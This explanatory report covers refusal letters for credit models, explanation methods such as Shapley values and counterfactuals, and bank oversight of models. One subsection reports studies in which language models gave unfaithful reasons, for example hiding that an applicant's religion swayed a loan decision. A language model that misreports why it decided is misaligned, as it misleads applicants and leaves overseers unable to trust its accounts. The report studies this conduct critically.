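> A computer model estimated a 12% chance that you would fall 90 days behind on this loan within a year. Our software refuses applications at 10% or above, and no employee reviewed yours. You can find the model's name, version and developer at [link], along with the types, categories and named sources of the data it used. You can also ask for your personal data, correct factual errors, and ask a trained employee to reconsider your application.

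Under the August draft, a lender that sends a federal notice would only need to add the instructions and rights, so it could probably leave out the 12%. But the act allows a combined notice only if it meets all of Colorado's disclosure requirements, so a cautious bank would at least describe the model's role.

Suppose a woman in Vienna with the same finances applies to the bank's Austrian branch for €10,000 and asks how it reached its decision.

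> Our model decided your application without any employee's involvement. It used your application form, your file at [credit agency] and, with your consent, your bank account records. The two things that raised your estimated risk most were using 91% of your card limits and missing a payment four months earlier. If you had been using 45% of your limits, with everything else the same, the model would have estimated a 9% risk and we would have approved the loan. You can tell us why you disagree, contest the decision and ask an employee to review it.

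The US letter would probably not meet the legal requirements in Vienna because it names two factors without explaining how the model used them. The Austrian answer would not meet those in Colorado because it lacks the details about the credit report and the bank's regulator, and the instructions Colorado requires for finding the model's version and developer. It could also arrive too late, since the GDPR gives the bank a month from her request, whereas US credit law requires a notice even if she never asks.

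A notice that met only Colorado's rules might not satisfy US credit law either. Under the August draft, "credit score and length of employment" count as specific reasons, but under Regulation B it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on the lender's own scoring system.

The bank could send every applicant all of this information, but the letter should make clear that the example about card use describes the model on the day of the decision and is not a promise of a later loan. Otherwise, an applicant might spend months reducing her balances to 45%, apply again, and be refused again under a newer version of the model.

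## How explanations are produced, and whether they are accurate

The refusal letter in Colorado gave two main reasons, heavy card use and a recent missed payment. The credit model produced only the 12% score, and separate software produced the reasons by working out which inputs had raised it. If that software is wrong, the applicant may spend months fixing something that barely affected her score, or fail to check the one incorrect entry in her credit file. She needs reasons that accurately describe how the model scored her and that she can use.

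### Models simple enough to read

A *scorecard* gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists credit risk among its common uses. Suppose the bank replaced its present model with a scorecard that had a pass mark of 170. In this invented example, the applicants who just passed averaged 173 points, and the woman scored 130.

| Characteristic | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against that average | Maximum points | Shortfall against the maximum |
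|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Card use | 20 | 48 | 28 | 60 | 40 |
| Time since last missed payment | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 55 | 45 | −10 | 60 | 5 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 173 | 43 | 255 | 125 |

Which reason comes first depends on the *baseline*, the record against which the lender compares the applicant. She lost the most points on card use when compared with people who just passed, but on the missed payment when compared with a perfect score. The lender therefore has to choose a baseline even when the model is readable and anyone can check the arithmetic.

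Scorecards are also crude, because the points for one category traditionally ignore the rest of the borrower's record. Lenders base them on how common the category is among defaulters compared with other borrowers. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, using 85% of a card limit therefore counts the same for someone with a clean fifteen-year credit history as for someone with a two-year history and recent missed payments.

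An *explainable boosting machine* is a more flexible kind of readable model. It learns a curve for each feature and adds up the values the curves give for an applicant, so staff can see exactly what each feature contributed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as comparable in accuracy to leading opaque models. Staff could reasonably inspect 20 curves but would struggle with 300.

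### Shapley values

The bank's current model adds up the results of many decision trees and has no table of points. Lenders usually explain such models with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here, the method divides the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score among the factors in her file.

In a model that uses two factors, income and card use, and gives better applicants higher scores, a baseline record scores 600. Replacing only the baseline's income with the applicant's raises the score to 620. Replacing only the card use lowers it to 560, and replacing both gives 570. The effect of each factor depends on which one the software changes first, so the method averages over both orders.

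| Order of change | Effect of income | Effect of card use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income first | 600 to 620: +20 | 620 to 570: −50 |
| Card use first | 560 to 570: +10 | 600 to 560: −40 |
| Average | +15 | −45 |

The two averages add up to −30, which is the whole difference between 600 and 570. For any number of factors n, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

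The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the score when the factors in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep their baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the effect of adding factor i to S. The first bracket is the weight given to that effect, which is the share of all possible orders of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. With two factors, each weight is one half.

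The number of combinations doubles with every added factor. Six factors need 64 scores for each baseline record, and 30 would need more than a billion, so software such as SHAP uses shortcuts or approximations.

To turn these values into *reason codes*, the bank first groups its features into factors it can name in a letter. Card balance, card limit and the share in use belong together, because changing one alone would create an impossible record. The software then calculates a value for each group, discards the groups that helped the applicant, ranks the rest, and looks up a standard phrase for each of the top four at most. In the two-factor example, only card use becomes a reason, because income raised her score.

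Sudjianto and Burakov warn that the value for a group of features generally differs from the sum of the features' individual values, so the bank should group the features before it calculates the values. A large value for the card group also doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, so someone has to word the explanation carefully.

### How the baseline changes the reasons

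The bank could instead compare the same applicant with a better-paid baseline record that scores 650. Her own score is still 570. Replacing only the baseline's income with hers gives 600, and replacing only its card use with hers gives 620. Income therefore contributes −50 and card use −30, whichever is replaced first. Her income counted in her favour in the previous comparison but is now the main reason for refusal, although neither she nor the model has changed.

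Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit files to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had just passed, and then with the people in that group whose files were most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the fitted model with the true risks behind the simulation, it changed for only about 7%.

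In the most pronounced of the selected cases, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her card limits. When she was compared with a random sample, which also used 53% on average, card use hardly counted and missed payments ranked first in the explanation. Card use ranked first when she was compared with similar applicants, who had all missed payments but used only 27% of their limits.

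When she was compared with the random sample, the second reason was the length of her credit history, and her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built the simulation so that a short history lowered the risk of people with high card use, which may not be true of real lending. But a letter that said only "length of credit history" would have led her to think her history was too short.

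The purpose of the letter can narrow the choice of baseline. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a procedure proposed by a US bank and argue for a baseline close to the pass mark, because the letter has to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved. The bank's procedure allows such a baseline, but its worked example used a much stronger record, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

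They also found a problem that a better baseline does not solve. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 units each to history and card use, so a letter listing the two largest factors would name missed payments and enquiries. Yet lowering card use alone would remove all 4 units, more than fixing either named factor. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

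Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both get a value of zero. A bank could calculate both rankings and have an employee review the cases where they differ.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation*, such as "approved if card use were below 40%", describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Software finds one by altering the applicant's record until the model approves it, usually looking for the smallest change that works.

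Many changes may work. An applicant might also get the loan with card use at 60% and a missed payment ten months old, or by asking for $6,000. With ten features, the software could alter any of 1,023 sets of features. To pick the "smallest" change, it needs a way to compare a 20-point cut in card use with an extra $500 of monthly income. The programmer who chooses how to weigh them largely decides what advice the applicant gets.

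A search without constraints will also return impossible changes, such as becoming younger or undoing a missed payment. The programmer can rule out such changes, and can specify that adding five years to an account's age also adds five years to its owner's age.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, used limits of this kind to test ordinary reason codes. One of their datasets, from the credit-scoring company FICO, covers applicants for loans secured on their homes. Their logistic regression, a simple type of model, refused 56% of applicants. Of those refused, 41% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, and 37% only by changing two or more together. The other 22% could not have reversed it by any possible change.

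They then produced up to four reasons for each refused person. With SHAP, 77% of the explanations included no feature that could reverse the refusal if it alone were changed. With LIME, another common method, the figure was 93%. Leaving out features that nobody can change reduced the SHAP figure only to 70%. The results varied by dataset, and on a larger one the SHAP figure was 47%.

This test is strict, because it fails a letter even if changing two of the named features together would work. A reason that the applicant cannot change may also be true and may help her find an error. The study therefore shows that reason codes are often poor advice, but it does not show that they are false.

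Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by *responsiveness*, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In their small example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two thirds. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores zero because she cannot change it. The most responsive feature may not be what counted most against her, so a lender that must tell her the principal reasons for a denial would still have to give the reason codes alongside this advice.

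Some of the advice to applicants was absurd. One applicant who was using 99% of his credit would have been approved if he had been using 66%, but not if he had been using 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. A bank that finds such a case should correct the model, for example by retraining it so that a higher income can never raise the predicted risk.

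### Testing the explanations

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is accurate because the tests for accuracy conflict. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

One of these tests keeps only the named factors and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes the named factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either high card use or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. A letter that names only card use passes the first test, because high card use alone is enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because the model would still refuse her for the missed payment after she paid down her cards. The second test is more useful to her if she plans to apply again.

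Different explanation methods often disagree too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Much of this disagreement is expected, because the methods calculate different things or use different baselines. A bank that compares two methods should first give them the same baseline and the same groups of features. Any disagreement that remains is worth investigating.

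Retraining can also change how features are ranked. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that retraining with a different random seed made the ranking unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, and over 20 rounds of retraining SHAP can rank each first about half the time.

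They also gave a computer-checked proof that no method can avoid this. If two features such as income and the debt ratio are nearly interchangeable, some equally good models will rely more on one and some more on the other. Any ranking of the two that stays the same across these models must be wrong for some of them, unless it declares a tie. They propose averaging each feature's Shapley-based importance over at least 25 models, and reporting a tie where the averages do not clearly separate two features.

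Averaging over 25 models suits a bank that wants to know which features matter in general. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the average does not describe the model that refused the applicant. The 68% also concerns each feature's overall importance, not the reasons given to individuals. For the letter, the bank could group the two features and name them together, so that chance in training does not decide which one the applicant reads about.

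A simple model built to imitate a complex one could match all of its decisions and still give the wrong reasons for them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types that made the same predictions, and found that they relied on different features. Lenders commonly take their reasons from an imitation of this kind, and they cannot assume those reasons are accurate just because the decisions match.

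### Whether to use only readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, it could replace it. She also disputed that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, which is what lenders mostly use.

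Some recent comparisons support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 out of 1 for an explainable boosting machine that screens people for heart disease, and 0.8440 for the best opaque model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested three variants of a neural network that are easier to read on 55 datasets. They were right in 82.8% to 82.9% of cases, against 83.3% for the best opaque version. The variants show how much weight each past case had in a prediction, but a neural network still determines which cases are similar, so Rudin might not accept them as readable.

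Credit specialists report a larger gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites Lessmann and colleagues' 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) says the advantage over logistic regression is too large for lenders to give up.

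The two sides are partly comparing different models. The large gaps are mostly between complex models and simple ones such as logistic regression, while the small gaps involve newer readable models that can fit curved relationships. The heart-disease result may not carry over to credit, and the 2015 benchmark is too old to settle how well a modern readable model would do. One compromise is to take the most useful effects from decision trees and add them to a logistic regression.

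Readable models also have drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets and found that those designed to be as sparse as possible took much longer to train. Readable models can also be unstable in the way Caraker and colleagues describe. For example, the lasso, a readable method that drops unneeded features, may give all the weight to income and none to the debt ratio, then do the reverse after retraining.

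The bank can use its own applicants to measure the gap in AUC between its present model and an explainable boosting machine. It already lets the owner release a retrained version whose AUC has fallen by 0.01, so if the explainable model comes within that margin, the bank would have little reason to keep the opaque one. If the gap is 0.04, switching would make the letters clearer, but it would also lead to more defaults and more refusals of applicants who would have repaid.

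### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model may put another system's decision into words, or make the decision itself and then explain it. The bank's letter-drafting system does only the first. The danger is that a letter will be fluent even when it is wrong. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) concludes that language models are suited to describing a ranking of factors produced by another method, and should not replace that method.

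An explanation can give a true reason for a refusal and still mislead by omitting another. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude it. The model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

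When several reasons applied, the most capable models named enough of them to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. The average for the most capable models fell to 84% when there were four or more separate reasons. Asking for every reason helped the weaker models considerably, and three small models did best, at 95%, when the prompt supplied all the reasons. One of the stronger open models fell from 97% to 58% when given the decision but not the rules.

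These figures are generous because they count an explanation as a success if some change to the facts it names would work, even if the explanation does not suggest that change. Arunkumar V had 13 models write to the applicant and then applied their advice exactly as written. The advice led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

A second language model can check the letters if it is asked whether acting on the explanation would work. When Arunkumar V asked three models this question, the best of them distinguished useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly. When asked instead whether the stated reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of explanations, and the marks barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones.

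The problem is more serious if the language model also makes the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models invented loan applications, along with job and university applications. They changed one detail at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of answers, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant but outweighed by good credit for the other.

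The effect is small, and the model is no longer new. But an applicant refused in this way would get a letter about her debts and could not tell from it that religion had mattered.

Earlier experiments found similar omissions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work from 2023 and 2025 in which models often took an answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites 2025 research suggesting that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task. A routine loan decision may be too easy to require such reasoning.

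In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between encyclopedia entries and list what was missing from an entry they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints named a fact that the entry did contain. In other cases, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two did not confirm this result.

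A language model's stated reasons carry some information about its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a language model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately after reading its explanations. But some explanations were badly misleading. One model explained its choice in a dilemma about whether to swerve, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

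A lender therefore should not copy a language model's stated reason into a refusal letter without testing it. The lender would have to change the stated factor in the application and see whether the decision changed, then do the same for factors missing from the explanation. It would also have to repeat each test, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs on the same input. A far simpler approach is to make the decision with the credit model, calculate the reasons from that model, and use the language model only for the wording.

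### Whether explanations help human reviewers

The bank's loan officers may also see the reasons when they review a refusal. There is only limited experimental evidence that this helps them catch the model's mistakes.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or very persuasive style. The explanations did not make people more accurate. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction, and explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The paper also cites a 2022 analysis of many studies, which found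 that explanations based on features or rules often had no benefit over showing the prediction alone.

Results differ by task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving logic problems from a law school entrance test were most accurate, and best at recovering from errors, when they had explanations from a language model. One plausible reason is that a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question. By contrast, a loan officer who is told that an applicant's card use raised the predicted risk cannot check from the file whether the increase should have been that large.

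The reader's experience with AI may also matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined how often people switched to a wrong answer suggested by AI. With a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched 73% of the time, and those with some experience 37% of the time. With bar charts, those with some experience switched 59% of the time, so no format was safest for everyone.

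None of these experiments used loan officers, who know their task better than the participants did and see far more cases. The bank could run its own test on 40 old applications with known outcomes, deliberately giving ten of them wrong scores. Half the officers would see each score with its reasons, and the other half would see only the score. If the officers who see the reasons catch fewer of the ten errors, the bank should show the reasons only after an officer has recorded a decision.

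## Who does the work inside an organisation, and how well it is done

Somebody has to design the bank's test of its loan officers, find time for it and act on the result. Every other check on the credit model also needs someone with the time and authority to do it. Organisations therefore set up jobs, meetings and sign-offs for these checks.

### Builders, validators and auditors

Large banks usually split the work among three groups, called the *three lines of defence*. The business team that builds and uses a model is responsible for it. A risk or validation group that does not report to that team checks the model. Internal auditors then check whether both groups followed the bank's policy, and report to the board of directors.

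An auditor might pick ten version changes to the credit model from the past year and look for the test results, validator's report and approval behind each one. She would not normally recalculate the model's accuracy. She can also find problems that nobody else has a reason to report. For example, if the head of consumer lending wants a quick release and the validator is behind on her work, a superficial review may suit them both.

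Lawyers advise whether the bank may use a particular feature, compliance officers check the fairness tests and refusal letters, and a privacy officer decides which personal data the model may use. One executive, often the chief risk officer, answers to the board for all the bank's models and chairs a committee that approves the important ones.

Teams that test generative AI may divide the work differently. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes the jobs of four practitioners. A senior manager is responsible for the rules for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and reports to the company's leaders on how well it is going. A compliance lead runs safety tests before release and tracks the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. A research scientist chooses the areas for testers to probe and compares model versions. A risk lead classifies reported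 failures by severity. These descriptions do not identify who could stop a release.

### The credit model's year

Here is how the bank in the running example might assign signatures for its credit model over a year. The roles are typical, but the details are invented.

| Date | Event | Who signs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | Data scientists finish version 3.2 | Lead data scientist, for the tests and documents | The model's owner, the head of consumer lending |
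| 20 February | Validation | Validator, for the report and its condition | Validator |
| 24 February | Legal and privacy review | Compliance officer, for the fairness tests and letters; privacy officer, for the use of bank account data | Either officer |
| 27 February | Model committee meets | Chief risk officer; owner, who accepts the condition | Chief risk officer |
| 3 March | Release | IT release manager | Release manager, if a signature is missing |
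| July | Version 3.3 replaces version 3.2 | Owner and validator | Either of them |
| September | Internal audit | Head of audit, for a report to the board | The board, if the report is bad enough |
| November | Renters start to pay late | Owner, for the cause; validator and compliance officer, for the correction | Owner, chief risk officer or compliance officer |
| February 2027 | Yearly review | Validator | Chief risk officer |

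The compliance and privacy officers sign off in late February, but they should start work months earlier, when the data scientists choose the features. If the privacy officer first hears about the bank account data on 24 February, she has to choose between delaying the launch and approving something she has barely examined.

The committee is most useful when people disagree. Suppose the owner thinks it would cost too much to have an employee review each refusal of an applicant with a short credit history. The chief risk officer can hear both sides, decide, and record the reason. But a committee that meets once a month can hold up a simple release for weeks, which gives staff a reason to describe a significant change as routine. The bank avoids some of this by letting the owner and the validator approve a retrained version between meetings.

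Stopping a model should take fewer signatures than starting one. The owner of the credit model may hesitate to suspend it if her bonus depends on the number of loans, so two other people can also suspend it. Any one of the three can act alone, but the owner and the validator must both sign before the model runs again. The bank should also name someone who can switch it off at weekends.

In September, the auditors might find that an employee confirmed most of the short-history refusals in under a minute each. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that a reviewer can be formally "in the loop" without the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to oversee a system properly, and recommends that organisations check whether reviewers have them. The bank can check whether the employee has enough time by calculating her caseload. If 5% of its 50,000 yearly applicants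 have short histories and the model refuses 40% of them, she has about four cases each working day. If the share of short histories rose to 20%, she would have 16 a day, and a loan officer working full-time can decide only 15.

Some regulators also doubt that a human reviewer is the most important safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. Human review at the bank depends on that accountability, because only someone senior can give the reviewer enough time or suspend the model when she runs out of time.

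### A bank's programme and a hospital's

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, described its arrangements in annual reports that predate the April 2026 guidance. The business that uses a model owns it. A separate model risk group reviews and approves new models and material changes before use. The group must also approve each model's tier, which depends on the model's complexity, the bank's exposure and how heavily the bank relies on the model. The bank can let staff use a model before review as an exception, and the group may then require temporary limits. In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote that the bank had more than 400 uses of AI in production and more than 2,000 AI experts and data scientists, but he did not say how many people checked their work.

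Duke University's health system has a committee that oversees algorithms used in clinical decisions. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues described it in a medical informatics journal in 2022, when the committee was managing 52 models. A model has to pass a checkpoint between phases. After development, it goes through a *silent evaluation*, in which it runs on current patients but doctors do not act on its output, like the bank's shadow run. Staff then test whether it works in clinical practice before its general release. A bank that approves a credit model after testing it on old loans has no equivalent of this last test, unless it releases the model gradually and studies the results.

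Hospitals also hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss deaths and complications to work out what went wrong. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes similar reviews for clinical AI. The reviewers would be independent of the people who develop the AI or manage its vendors, and would report to the hospital's safety or quality committee. They could order corrections from clinical staff, IT staff and vendors, and track whether these were made. The hospital would decide in advance which failures were serious enough to report to its leaders or to outside authorities. Without these powers, the paper warns, the reviews may describe failures without leading anyone to correct them. This is only a proposal, but a bank could use the same design to review a batch of wrongful refusals.

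### How many validators a bank needs

Organisations rarely publish how many people review their models or how long each review takes, so a bank has to work out for itself how many reviewers it needs. In this invented example of a year's work, a bank has 60 models, with 10 in tier 1, 20 in tier 2 and 30 in tier 3.

| Work | Number | Weeks each | Total weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full validations of new or rebuilt tier 1 models | 4 | 8 | 32 |
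| Yearly reviews of the other tier 1 models | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Shorter reviews of tier 2 models | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Changes that go back to the validators | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Register checks of tier 3 models | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Total | | | 97 |

If a validator has 42 working weeks a year after holidays and training, the bank needs 2.3 validators. With two, it falls 13 weeks further behind every year, and after three years the backlog equals almost five full validations. With three, it has 29 spare weeks a year for urgent work. Three validators would cost the bank $600,000 a year, at $200,000 each including overheads.

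A bank that employs only two validators could hide the backlog by moving models into lower tiers, shortening the reviews or letting temporary approvals run on. It would do better to retire models that few people use, or to pay an outside firm to clear the backlog. The calculation also lets the head of validation show the board a 13-week shortfall, which is harder to ignore than a general complaint about workload.

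### What UK firms report

Firms that responded to a consultation by UK regulators said their existing governance structures were sufficient to address AI risks (Bank of England, *FS2/23*, 2023). Later surveys give reasons to doubt this.

The newest survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic reviews of their systems. At least four in ten therefore had a policy but did not report monitoring their systems.

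The regulators ran the survey, not a vendor with an interest in making the results look bad. Firms also have a reason to present themselves well to their own supervisors, which makes the low figures for monitoring more convincing. However, DIGIT gives no response rate, and the firms that took part may differ from those that did not. Some firms might also have left out controls they use only for some systems.

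The share of firms using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, although the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons between years. Systems from outside suppliers made up 39% of all systems reported and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Validators therefore often have to check their firm's most important systems without seeing inside them. Of the respondents, 34% said that limited transparency held back their use of outside systems.

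The surveys also suggest that responsibility is often spread widely. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported on the previous survey, in which 84% of firms had a person accountable for their approach to AI and 72% held executive leaders accountable. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. They may have divided the work sensibly, as in the table of signatures above, or each person may expect another to act. A bank can check by asking each of them who would suspend the credit model tonight. If their answers differ, responsibility for that decision is unclear.

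### Why reviews fail

Reviewers often depend on project teams to call them in. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with staff at German public bodies. People in departments that ran digital projects said they approached the governance teams themselves to start compliance checks and get approval. This works only if the project team recognises that it needs a check. The paper links arrangements such as steering teams of experts from several departments to more successful projects and smoother governance, though well-run projects may also be more likely to set up such teams.

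From the same interviews, the researchers concluded that well-established governance generally existed only where the law required it. Staff responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had considerable power, including vetoes over projects, but only one interviewee named an AI-specific body with formal authority. An organisation that wants an effective AI reviewer before the law requires one therefore has to grant that power itself, for example by refusing to fund a project without the reviewer's signature.

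Even a reviewer with authority may lack time. At the start-up in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), one AI governance officer had been translating legal requirements into technical language and urging colleagues to consider them as they rushed to launch products. The researchers held a 90-minute workshop that involved her colleagues in the work. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competes with product quality "for limited time and resources". The workshop made the officer's work more visible, but it gave nobody more time, and she still had final responsibility for compliance.

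Good forms and training do not solve this either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied an organisation whose governance team had produced templates, workflows and training modules for responsible AI (RAI), and coached staff in using them. People outside the team largely ignored the process, and many were dismissive even when the researchers asked them directly about possible harms. They saw responsible AI as abstract and peripheral, and often did not know why the tasks mattered for their own models. The researchers suggest reaching such people through memorable stories. At the bank, a data scientist might be more willing to test for blanks after hearing about a reliable applicant who looked risky because a data feed was blank, or about safe applicants the model refused, than after being given another form.

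A data scientist can also fill in a template without testing anything, for example by writing "no fairness concerns" without comparing approval rates. The bank can make this harder by asking for the test results and a link to the code that produced them, and by having the validator re-run a few of the tests, chosen at random.

These studies are small, and none examined a bank's validation group. Unlike the start-up and most of the German bodies, banks have faced pressure from examiners, though US examiners now ask for less.

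### What supervisors learned in 2026

Breeden and Woods, senior officials at the Bank of England, told the Chancellor in an April letter that the adoption of AI was among the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory priorities for 2026. The authority had already met with banks and insurers in late 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for special AI rules. In similar sessions, chief risk officers discussed how to manage model risk in practice, including explainability, data quality and ongoing monitoring.

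On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its programmes for testing AI with firms, according to its *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three main subjects: the treatment of consumers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. A media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The last of these fits the survey, in which only half of firms reported monitoring.

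It is harder to tell how common or serious the failings were. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 companies and would follow up with tougher supervision and enforcement. That count could include anything from an out-of-date document to a model that harms customers. Lawyers who advise firms on such investigations also have some interest in predicting them.

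Firms also disagree with the regulator about how useful the paper is. The FCA has long said that it will not write AI-specific rules, and it offered the examples to help firms apply existing rules. David Rundle (2026), a lawyer at BCLP, objects that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. This lack of clarity matters to individuals because UK rules make named senior managers personally accountable for their areas. An executive responsible for a credit model would want to know, before something goes wrong, how much monitoring is enough. The FCA could reply that the answer depends on the model, but it could still publish worked examples for a few common models.

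More is publicly known about what US regulators have asked banks about AI than about how the banks answered. The OCC and the Federal Reserve asked whether AI systems could reach or infer data beyond their limits, whether the bank could shut a system down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. PYMNTS adds that the supervisors said they only wanted to understand how banks use AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three US regulators were also asking about Chinese-developed models and the control of increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption.

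Both reports rely on unnamed sources and describe no findings about individual banks. US examination results are normally confidential, so outsiders may never learn how many banks could not switch a system off. The reported questions are mostly about security, vendors and stability, so a bank could answer them all well and still turn down reliable applicants.

### Whether governance reduces harm

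A bank that follows all of this advice will spend a good deal of money, and the surveys do not show whether applicants benefit, because they count policies and controls rather than wrongful refusals or other harm. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), which reviewed earlier reviews of the research, calls for more empirical validation of governance practices and notes that researchers use the word "governance" inconsistently. So there is no good basis for assuming that a certificate or a committee improves a model's decisions.

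The question is difficult to study, partly because incident logs record only the faults that an organisation finds. Suppose lender A has ten faults in its models and finds nine, while lender B has fifteen and finds three. Lender A's log would show three times as many faults, although it has one undiscovered fault and lender B has twelve. Certified organisations may also have been more careful than others before certification, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of their earlier habits to certification.

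The April 2026 guidance may create a useful comparison, because some US banks will stop yearly reviews and others will keep them. Researchers could follow both groups and compare, for example, how long faulty versions stayed in use. But the banks will choose whether to stop, and those that do may have simpler models. A large bank could run a fairer test by introducing a new kind of review in randomly chosen departments first, then comparing them with the departments still waiting.

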